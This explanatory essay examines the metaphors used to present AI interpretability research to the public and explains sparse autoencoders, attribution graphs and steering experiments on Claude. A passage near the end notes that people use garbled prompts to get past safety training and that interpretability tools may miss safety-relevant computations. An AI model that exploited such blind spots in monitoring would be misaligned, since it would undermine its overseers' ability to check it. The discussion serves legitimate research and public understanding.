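# Microscope, MRI and biology metaphors in public communication about AI interpretability

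## What do interpretability researchers study, and how is their work described to the public?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations as well as its outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The work involves a great deal of arithmetic on very long lists of numbers. Researchers seldom start with the arithmetic when they talk to the public, and instead talk about microscopes, brain scans, biology and thoughts. Journalists repeat these words or add others. Judging whether such a word fits requires understanding what the researchers did, including some of the arithmetic.

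### From text to numbers and back

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers to make new lists. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure to get the next one. The intermediate lists, which the model computes between the input and the final probabilities, are called *activations*.

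The multiplication uses a second set of numbers, the parameters, whose values no engineer chooses. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* gives the usual account of how training sets them. The parameters start at random values. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters.

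Suppose a very small model receives the text "She put the dough in the" and outputs "oven". Just before the output, its activation consists of three numbers, (3, 5, 2), where a real model would have thousands. The developers can print those numbers and every parameter used to compute them, and they could redo the arithmetic on paper and get "oven". They still wouldn't know what the 5 represents, because training only tested whether the next word was right and never assigned the number a meaning. To find out what the model would output if the previous sentence had been about a bank robbery, they would have to run it again.

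Quanta Magazine compares interpretability researchers' position to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". The lack of an explanation has practical consequences. Fortune (2025) reported that developers struggle to predict when a model will make things up and cannot say why some tricks for getting past its safety limits work better than others, and that some businesses hesitate to use the models at all.

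### Features, sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering

A single neuron (one position in the list of numbers) is active for many unrelated things, although researchers at first hoped that each would stand for one thing, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of a set of tools for studying the company's Gemma 2 models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper from Anthropic, mention the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Concepts therefore share neurons, and each concept corresponds to a pattern across several of them, called a *feature*. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, describe a feature geometrically, as a direction in the space of activations.

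Suppose the invented model has three neurons and four features:

- baking: (1, 1, 0)
- a place comes next: (0, 1, 1)
- money: (1, 0, 1)
- French text: (1, −1, 1)

Then the activation is 3 times the baking feature plus 2 times the "a place comes next" feature, since 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 5, 2). The 5 is the sum of 3 from baking and 2 from the place feature.

Nobody hands researchers the four patterns, of course. They train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find them. Its first half takes in an activation and puts out a strength for each candidate feature. Its second half multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results, in an attempt to rebuild the activation:

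activation ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the use of many features at once, hence the name "sparse". In the invented case, there are endless ways to make (3, 5, 2) from the four patterns if negative amounts are allowed, but every mixture other than baking-plus-place needs at least three patterns. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the right answer. For real models, Google DeepMind uses an example to defend the assumption that only a few features are needed at once. A model will draw on relativity when the question is about Einstein, and probably won't when it is about omelettes. The company writes that researchers "hope" the resulting patterns are the ones the language model itself uses.

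The autoencoder's features are numbered but unlabeled, so the last step is to label them. Researchers collect the pieces of text on which a feature is active and look for what they have in common. One Gemma feature was active on phrases like "hot cakes", "rich like Croesus" and "hit the nail on the head", so the team concluded that it was apparently related to idioms. If a feature in the invented model responds to "dough", "yeast" and "sourdough", someone will label it "baking", though "fermentation" would fit those three words just as well.

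Real dictionaries are very large. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features, which the company defined as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable". For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, many of them probably overlapping. This used about 15% as much computing power as training the larger Gemma model. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported over 30 million features in one mid-sized Claude model and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

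A *circuit* is a set of connected features that together contribute to a behaviour. In the invented model, the word "dough" raises the baking feature, "put … in the" raises the place feature, and together they raise the probability of "oven". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar circuit in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was given a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas raised features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the probability of "Austin". They found the circuit with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features and steps that led to an output.

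A baking feature might be active whenever bread comes up without affecting the output. Researchers test for an effect by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to see how the output changes. If they remove the three parts of baking from (3, 5, 2) and add three parts of money, the activation becomes (3, 2, 5). If the invented model now outputs "bank", the two features had some effect on the output. The first number is 3 before the swap because of baking and 3 afterward because of money, so anyone watching only that neuron would see no change. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of swap on the Dallas sentence, replacing Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

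The field's best-known public demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", also used steering. Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and Amodei recalls that the bridge then came up in unrelated conversations.

Such experiments give stronger evidence than observation alone, but they can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that even when strong evidence places a concept in one part of a model, changing a different part can sometimes alter it. Researchers have also switched off a component and found that others took over its function. This makes it hard to interpret a steering experiment that finds no effect.

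### How a metaphor carries meaning

Linguists have terms for what happens when someone calls an autoencoder a microscope, and much of this vocabulary comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (Esbrí-Blasco, 2024) explains the theory. A metaphor has a *source*, which is familiar, and a *target*, which people try to understand by mapping parts of the source onto it. In "love is a journey", lovers become travellers and their troubles become obstacles on the road, so people use what they know about travel to reason about love. Each source highlights some attributes of the target and hides others. Lakoff later added a constraint, the Invariance Principle, under which a mapping preserves the structure of the source while staying consistent with the target.

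The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who published her structure-mapping theory in 1983, was more specific about what people transfer in an analogy. They transfer relations between objects and mostly leave out the attributes of single objects. A pupil who hears that an atom is like the solar system should infer that small bodies revolve around a large one, but not that the nucleus has the sun's heat or colour. Relations that form a connected system transfer more readily than isolated ones. Once people have matched the parts they know about, they tend to infer further relations that nobody mentioned. Analogies teach through these inferences, but the inferences can be wrong, as when some pupils conclude from the solar system that electrons follow neat orbits.

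Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the documentation for a later version of the same tools, explains its microscope comparison more fully than most. The autoencoders break activations down into concepts, "just as biologists use microscopes to study the individual cells of plants and animals". The autoencoder corresponds to the microscope, the activation to the tissue, and the feature to the cell. Google's point is that an instrument shows the small units that make up a larger thing. But people who have used a microscope at school also know that the cells were there before anyone looked, and that two people at the same eyepiece see the same cells. Google claimed neither of these about autoencoders in that sentence, but a listener may well assume both. Finding out whether they hold requires studying autoencoders themselves.

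### The images in circulation

Sparse autoencoders, a single interpretability method, have been described to the public through several images. Google DeepMind introduced them as a microscope, and InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) repeated the word for the newer release. Amodei counts the features they find as progress towards an "MRI". OpenAI presented its 16 million features in the drier language of "neural activity", which still evokes the brain, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*.

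The microscope metaphor has also been applied to different methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used "microscope" for the work with circuits and attribution graphs, alongside "AI biology" and the "thoughts" of its title. The trade press also mixed metaphors. Waters (2025) used both "microscope" and "thought" in the headline *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*. Futurism likened Anthropic's tracing tools to the MRIs that doctors use, then quoted Josh Batson, a researcher at the company: "This is very much a biological type of analysis." Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* focused on the biology metaphor. Someone who reads all of these could reasonably suppose that the microscope and the MRI are two separate tools.

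In 2026 a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, made metaphors of reading and translation more prominent. It learns to describe an activation in words from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The company also speaks of translating in its announcement thread, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reproduces.

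Developers often hedge when they describe this work. Google DeepMind put "microscope" in quotation marks. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offered a way to "trace the thoughts" of a model, but added that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps. Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* says researchers can work out what a model is "thinking" only "to some limited degree". Headlines have less room for such qualifications. Waters puts the reference to a microscope in quotation marks but not the reference to thought. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* uses them for "thinking" but not when it describes a model planning ahead.

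The right-hand column below follows from what each word ordinarily means and is not the result of a poll.

| Image | A public use | Technique behind it | What a lay reader would naturally infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Google DeepMind, 31 July 2024: "a kind of 'microscope'" | Sparse autoencoders | The parts were always there, and the instrument makes them visible |
| Biology | Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 27 March 2025, in their title | Features and circuits, by way of attribution graphs | The model resembles a living thing, with organs that have functions |
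| Brain scan or MRI | Amodei, April 2025: a "brain scan" as a long-run aspiration | None yet; a future check-up that would build on features and circuits | A machine takes a picture of the whole and an expert finds the disease in it |
| Reading thoughts | Anthropic, 7 May 2026: "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | Natural language autoencoders | The model has private thoughts, and researchers now know what they are |
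| Tracing | Anthropic, 29 May 2025: "trace the thoughts of a large language model" | Attribution graphs | An unbroken trail runs from question to answer, and someone has followed it |
| Translating | Anthropic's thread of May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*: "translate its activations into human-readable text" | Natural language autoencoders | Activations are a language, and the English means the same as the original |
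| Black box | The Decoder, on OpenAI's work of June 2024: large models "are still 'black boxes'" | None; the word describes the problem that sparse autoencoders address | Nobody can see anything inside, until research opens the lid |

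## Why do researchers compare language models to living things?

Researchers have argued for the biology comparison at greater length than for most of these metaphors, and they began years before ChatGPT, with networks that sorted photographs. They thought that to understand such a network they would have to study it like a laboratory animal, by watching what it did and then interfering with it.

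### From "AI neuroscience" to biology

In 2016 the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus, a science magazine, that he was trying to understand networks "in the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans". He and his colleagues had written software that showed in real time how each artificial neuron responded to a webcam picture. One neuron seemed to respond to faces. Neuroscientists had needed scanners to find a region for faces in the human brain, but Yosinski needed only code to find this neuron. Nautilus called the networks "virtual organisms". By about 2017 the press was using the phrase "AI neuroscience". Science magazine covered the subject that July, with a video that drew on one of Yosinski's papers. The employer of one of his co-authors promoted the coverage in a post by Paige, *How AI detectives are cracking open the black box of deep learning*, which takes its title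 from the magazine.

Early doubters included Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who objected in the Nautilus article that a complex model allows many explanations and asked whether researchers would just pick the one they wanted. Yosinski's own results gave her some support. His software could also generate the picture that made a neuron respond most strongly. The results were ghostly but recognisable caricatures, as long as he restricted the software to pictures with the structure of real photographs. Without that restriction, it produced pure static, which the network labelled with full confidence.

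In *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned the comparison into a research programme. The essay begins with the microscope, which revealed cells and gave biologists a new kind of object to study and a new science. The group wondered whether neural networks had reached a similar, if more modest, point. They proposed to study an image network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, as a "cellular biology of deep learning".

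The OpenAI group even copied the format of early cell theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The third claim was badly wrong. The OpenAI group also made three claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that the connections between features form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The group called these claims speculative but thought them worth stating strongly, even if one turned out to be as wrong as Schwann's third.

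The comparison was partly meant to reassure. The group had noticed that interpretability researchers worried nobody took them seriously because their work was too qualitative, and pointed out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. By their account, microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings. That may be so, but researchers in a field that is making no progress can tell themselves the same story.

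The group also adopted a more demanding principle from the natural sciences, that claims must be falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its connections will do. The group collected seven kinds of evidence about a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves. They generated images that made the neurons respond, checked which photographs did so, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour took over. They also set the connections of a new detector by hand, based on their account of how the originals worked, and it behaved much like the originals.

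Five years later Lindsey and colleagues, with Olah among them, put "biology" in the title of their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The argument, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues add evolution to the comparison. Its basic principles are straightforward, and yet it has produced spectacularly intricate organisms. Training algorithms are also simple, and the mechanisms inside a trained model also seem to be complex. Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

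1. Developers write a simple rule for adjusting a model's parameters.
2. Applied over and over to a huge network, the rule produces intricate machinery.
3. Nobody designed the machinery, so nobody has a blueprint.
4. Reading the parameters one by one doesn't reveal how the machinery works.
5. Researchers therefore have to observe the model, guess at its mechanisms and test the guesses by experiment, as biologists do.

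The rule for predicting the next word is simple, but developers then train a model further on example dialogues to make it behave like an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues found traces of this later training in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features for harmful requests in general, which seem to have formed during that training out of features for particular kinds of harm. Evolution has no stage at which somebody with a purpose takes over, but breeding does, so a dairy cow may be a better comparison than a wild animal.

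There is good evidence that intricate machinery can arise without a designer, even in a small system. According to Nautilus, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software in 1996 to search for a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds, it found one that worked almost perfectly and had fewer components than any engineer would have used. Several of these had no physical connection to the rest, yet the circuit needed them. Thompson had to experiment on his own circuit to discover that the components affected one another through electromagnetic interference, which engineers usually try to prevent. The circuit failed when he copied the layout to another batch of components or changed the temperature.

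Reading the parameters didn't explain even the tiny invented model that answered "oven". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the situation as a paradox.

Even if the argument's premises are right, it follows only that researchers need experiments, not that the kind biologists do will give them the right answer. Checking whether it will requires trying biologists' methods on a machine whose workings are already known, as two researchers have done.

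### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as if it were a brain. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik inspired them by asking in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the joke, in which an engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each and observes what happens, such as a peculiar buzzing noise. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that they chose a chip because "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

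Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record everything that happened in it. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour, and then applied the standard methods.

Neuroscientists learn a good deal from brain injuries, so the pair jammed the transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The rest made no difference. Transistors carry out small, general steps, such as part of an addition, so none of the 186 is specific to a game like Donkey Kong. But one could look that way if Donkey Kong, while starting up, happened to add two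 numbers that require carrying a digit and the other games didn't. A transistor that handles the carrying would then seem specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods were no more reliable. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as a neuron in the visual system might, but Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were only by-products. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, although physically there is only one type. Some findings were correct, and one analysis identified the chip's clock signal and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But even together, the results did not show what an electrical engineering student knows about a processor, which is that it fetches an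 instruction, decodes it and carries it out on numbers in its registers.

The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, since it has one kind of part and no randomness. Jonas and Kording caution that a brain isn't a processor, that they used the methods naively, and that three games starting up is a narrow range of behaviour. They thought they would have learned far more from jamming transistors if they could also have controlled exactly which code the chip was running.

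Interpretability researchers can do something like this because they choose the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues compared their sentence about Dallas with the same sentence about Oakland, only one word differed. They also expected a specific answer, "Sacramento", after they swapped Texas for California, and that is much harder to get right by accident than "the game will stop". Labelling a feature by the texts on which it is active is closer to the brightness result and deserves the same suspicion, since the researcher sees what a part responds to and has to guess what it does. Interpretability researchers also lack a correct answer to check their findings against, which Jonas and Kording had for the chip. Jonas and Kording advised neuroscientists to try out methods on systems that people already understand, and this advice seems just as good for interpretability.

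### What researchers can do to a model that they can't do to a mouse

Interpretability researchers have far more access to a model than biologists have to an organism. They can read every parameter and activation, and change one number while leaving all the others alone. They can also repeat a run and get the same numbers. Chance can enter when the software picks a token, but Lindsey and colleagues avoided this in their study of a rhyming poem by always taking the most likely one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body. Only people who have a model's parameters can work this way, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's.

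The biology comparison is slightly misleading about why language models are hard to understand. A biologist may not know what a cell is doing because they have no way to measure it, whereas an interpretability researcher can have all the measurements of a network and still not know what it is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. It applies the methods of natural science to objects that are both artificial and formal, since a network is a mathematical function. Physicists observe something and look for the mathematics that describes it, while interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and run experiments to understand it.

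Models also lack the kind of family tree that living things have. Biologists can learn about human cells from yeast because humans and yeast have common ancestors. Olah and colleagues raised this problem by asking whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had completely different organelles and proteins. They had found the same two kinds of simple detector in four image networks of different designs, but described this evidence as anecdotal. If networks turned out to have little in common, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year", but developers have kept changing them.

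### "Grown more than they are built"

The best-known saying in this area is about how people make networks. Amodei credits Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei explains that a video game character says a line because a human programmed it in, whereas a generative AI system is more like a plant or a bacterial colony, for which the growers set only the high-level conditions. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about a tomato plant, which people can water and weed around without knowing how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it more strongly, writing that networks "aren't built; they're grown". In its 2025 announcement of the circuit work, Anthropic wrote that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

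That last sentence describes the strategies as arriving without anyone making them. One can object that such language obscures the developers' role. A tomato grower didn't write the tomato's genome and can blame the seed for a bad crop, but AI developers choose the architecture, the training data and the objective, and they decide when the model is good enough to sell. Saying that the model "grew that way" therefore sounds like an excuse if it gives someone dangerous advice.

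Defenders of the saying reply that it describes a real limit on design. A developer who dislikes something a model does can't delete the line of code responsible, because there is no such line. She can change the data or the objective, train again and see how the new model behaves.

A medical case in the Nautilus article shows that both sides have a point. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. One kind produced readable rules, including one to send home patients who also had asthma, for whom pneumonia is especially dangerous. The hospital's policy had been to put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that the records made asthma look protective. The model learned the rule from those records without anyone writing it. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who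 reported the case, were certain that the neural networks had learned it too, in a form nobody could read. But people chose to train on those records, and anyone who knew the hospital's policy could have predicted the problem.

"Grown" is accurate as a statement about design, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for the model. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites, even though he didn't design it, and developers who don't know what they have grown have even more reason to be careful about releasing it. Amodei's version of the saying at least mentions the people who set the conditions. Writers who use it could also say what those conditions are.

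### What kind of explanation would this be?

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, told *Nautilus* that any understanding of neural networks might resemble evolutionary biology rather than physics. He expected something like Darwin's *Origin of Species* rather than Newton's *Principia*, which would mean many cases, each with its own explanation, and few general laws.

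More recent philosophical work calls what the field produces *mechanistic explanation*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the thing to be explained. People who know the mechanism can see where to intervene. A physiologist gives this kind of explanation when describing how valves and contracting muscle produce a heartbeat, and an engineer does the same when explaining a pump. Williams and colleagues find such explanations in physics and economics as well as biology, so a researcher can offer one for a language model without supposing that the model resembles a living thing.

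Deciding what counts as a part of a model is harder. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms, but they say in a note that the analogy "shouldn't be taken too literally". They explain that cells are well defined, whereas their notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as their tools improve. When researchers use sparse autoencoders, their choices also affect how many features they find and how finely those features divide a subject.

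Williams and colleagues use biology to question the common assumption among researchers that a language model has one true set of features still to find. Life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without insisting that one of these levels is the real one. Likewise, someone who wants to control a model's output may need to divide the model up differently from someone who wants to detect deception.

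Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less relaxed about this. They hold that a network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the steps it computes, and they judge other explanations by how well they match it. Take the capital of the state containing Dallas. One explanation is that the model memorised "Austin" as the answer, and another is that it gets to Texas first. Both predict the right output, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. For *explanatory faithfulness* the steps in between have to match too. If sᵢ stands for the activations that an explanation gives for layer i, and xᵢ for the ones the model computes there, the requirement is

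sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i, over the inputs that the explanation is supposed to cover.

This standard is hard to meet. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found that a route through Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin both contributed to the answer, so an explanation that included only one would be incomplete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a conjecture they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They argue that the search for mechanisms is hopeless without it. The biology comparison probably makes the conjecture seem safer than it is, because people know that the study of cells succeeded.

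## What does the "AI microscope" show, and how much does it miss?

In April 2020 OpenAI published an early "AI microscope", a website called OpenAI Microscope that collected pictures of every significant neuron in eight image networks. If someone claimed that a certain neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, other researchers could look up all three in seconds and judge for themselves. The Next Web (2020) likened this to comparing cells under a real microscope. In OpenAI's more careful version of the metaphor, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, the location in the network is where you point the microscope, and the technique for making the picture is the lens. Visitors were browsing an atlas of pictures that software had drawn beforehand, though the pictures did show the networks' own neurons.

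Gemma Scope, the "microscope" that Google DeepMind released in July 2024, instead showed features, which a second network has to find first. The company trained such networks, called sparse autoencoders, for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, partly so that researchers could study how simple features combine into complex ones. An autoencoder doesn't show this by itself, because it breaks down one activation at a time. Finding "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at a later one doesn't establish that the first led to the second. With its microscope of March 2025, Anthropic tried to trace such connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model.

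### From model to diagram

Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. Circuit tracing replaces only the neurons. Researchers train features to approximate the output of a layer of neurons from the same input activation. A sparse autoencoder instead takes an activation apart and rebuilds that same activation. Because the features in circuit tracing imitate a step of the computation, researchers can examine what goes into a feature and what comes out of it.

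These features also work across layers. A feature that reads the activation at layer 1 can contribute to the output of every later layer. At layer 3, for example, the arithmetic is

a₃ = f(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the activation that enters the layer, a₃ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ₃ is the features' approximation of the neurons' real output, y₃. The function f sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts E and D to keep the squared difference between ŷ and y small while few features are active.

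The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on a small 18-layer model, whose replacement had an error of 11.5%. When they ran this smaller replacement on its own, it chose the same next token as the original model 50% of the time, in a test restricted to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The paper's introduction gives the 50% figure without naming the model, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a result about Claude.

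The copy chooses a different word from the original half the time, so it isn't a good guide to one particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Suppose the neurons in one layer of the invented "oven" model put out (3, 5, 2), and their replacement puts out (3, 4, 2). The error node adds (0, 1, 0). The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. These additions guarantee that the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way.

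The researchers can now calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them. These contributions add up to the later feature's strength, as long as the total is high enough to activate it. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 6. A Texas feature with a strength of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and a "say a capital" feature with a strength of 3 and a connection weight of 1 contributes 3. The remaining 1 comes from an error node, and nobody knows what it represents. The attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output.

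Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software prunes the graph by keeping the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group similar features by hand. In one case, where the model had to complete an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's first letter mattered for the task, so the team treated the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

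The researchers derived their hypothesis about Claude from a copy, so they test it on Claude itself. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the rest changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. Some of the agreement they found between features is trivial, because the way they change the features guarantees it. They give most weight to the effect on Claude's answer.

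### From Dallas to Sacramento

The graph for the Dallas sentence has two branches, which meet at "say Austin". One runs from Dallas to Texas, and the other from the word "capital" to a group the team labelled "say a capital". If Claude works like this too, suppressing one branch should not affect the other.

That is roughly what happened. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" led Claude to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

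The team obtained the California features by repeating the analysis on the Oakland version of the sentence. When they swapped these in, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas, not California. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the ending of that sentence, the swap would not obviously produce this answer. The team tried further swaps and needed a stronger intervention in some cases where the new features represented a place that wasn't a US state. They suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

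Besides the direct route from Dallas to "Austin", other parts of the computation were also hard to explain. One of the Texas features responds mainly to Texan law and government, which has little to do with this question. Near the end of the computation, another feature pushed against "Austin" just when that was the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are uncertain.

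### The carrot and the rabbit

In the other well-known example, Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

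When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The same change at any other token did not affect the ending. The rabbit features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that part too.

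Lindsey and colleagues then took a random sample of 25 poems and added "rabbit" or "green" to each. In 70% of cases, Claude's line ended in the added word. A verse about a bot named Claude included the line "who tried to be helpful and green". In another printed example, adding "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare". They present this as a success, which it is if the feature stands for the animal. But the line doesn't end in "rabbit", so the feature's label is probably too narrow.

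"Planning" is a fair word for this, if it means that the model holds possible endings in advance and that they influence the words leading up to them. The experiments support both parts for Claude itself. It is much less clear how often Claude plans. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they couldn't tell whether Claude doesn't always plan or the replacement model has no features for some of the planned words.

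### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, since they decided what counted as satisfying, but it is unusually frank for a company's paper about its own method. They published cases that worked, which they call a biased sample. They say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

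Some of the failures occur because the graphs take attention patterns as given and don't show how the model formed them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Claude continued with "Sally". Researchers have shown that in much simpler models, attention finds the right word by locating what followed "Aunt" the last time. But the graph shows only that Claude's answer came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model picked out that word. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributes this choice to a feature that marked B as the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model recognised the year. The team describes its graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

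Error nodes cause other failures. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues chose as representative of the small model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which have no inputs, so it could not be traced further. When the team gave Claude a request for malware with garbled letters and scattered capitals, Claude refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had set off the refusal. This matters because people who want to get past a model's safety training often write strange prompts on purpose. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, and that people should be only slightly reassured when it finds no problem.

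A graph shows only active features, so it omits those that matter because they are inactive. In Claude, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude makes something up about a name it half recognises requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

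Labels can also be wrong when everything else works. Researchers can check labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text alone, but the full set of sums showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They made numerous similar mistakes, and they wonder how much worse the labels must be for features that represent different kinds of refusal, where there is no complete list of harmful requests to check against.

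Anthropic estimated that this analysis takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, writing that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing takes longer. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each token of interest would need a separate graph.

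### How well does the comparison hold up?

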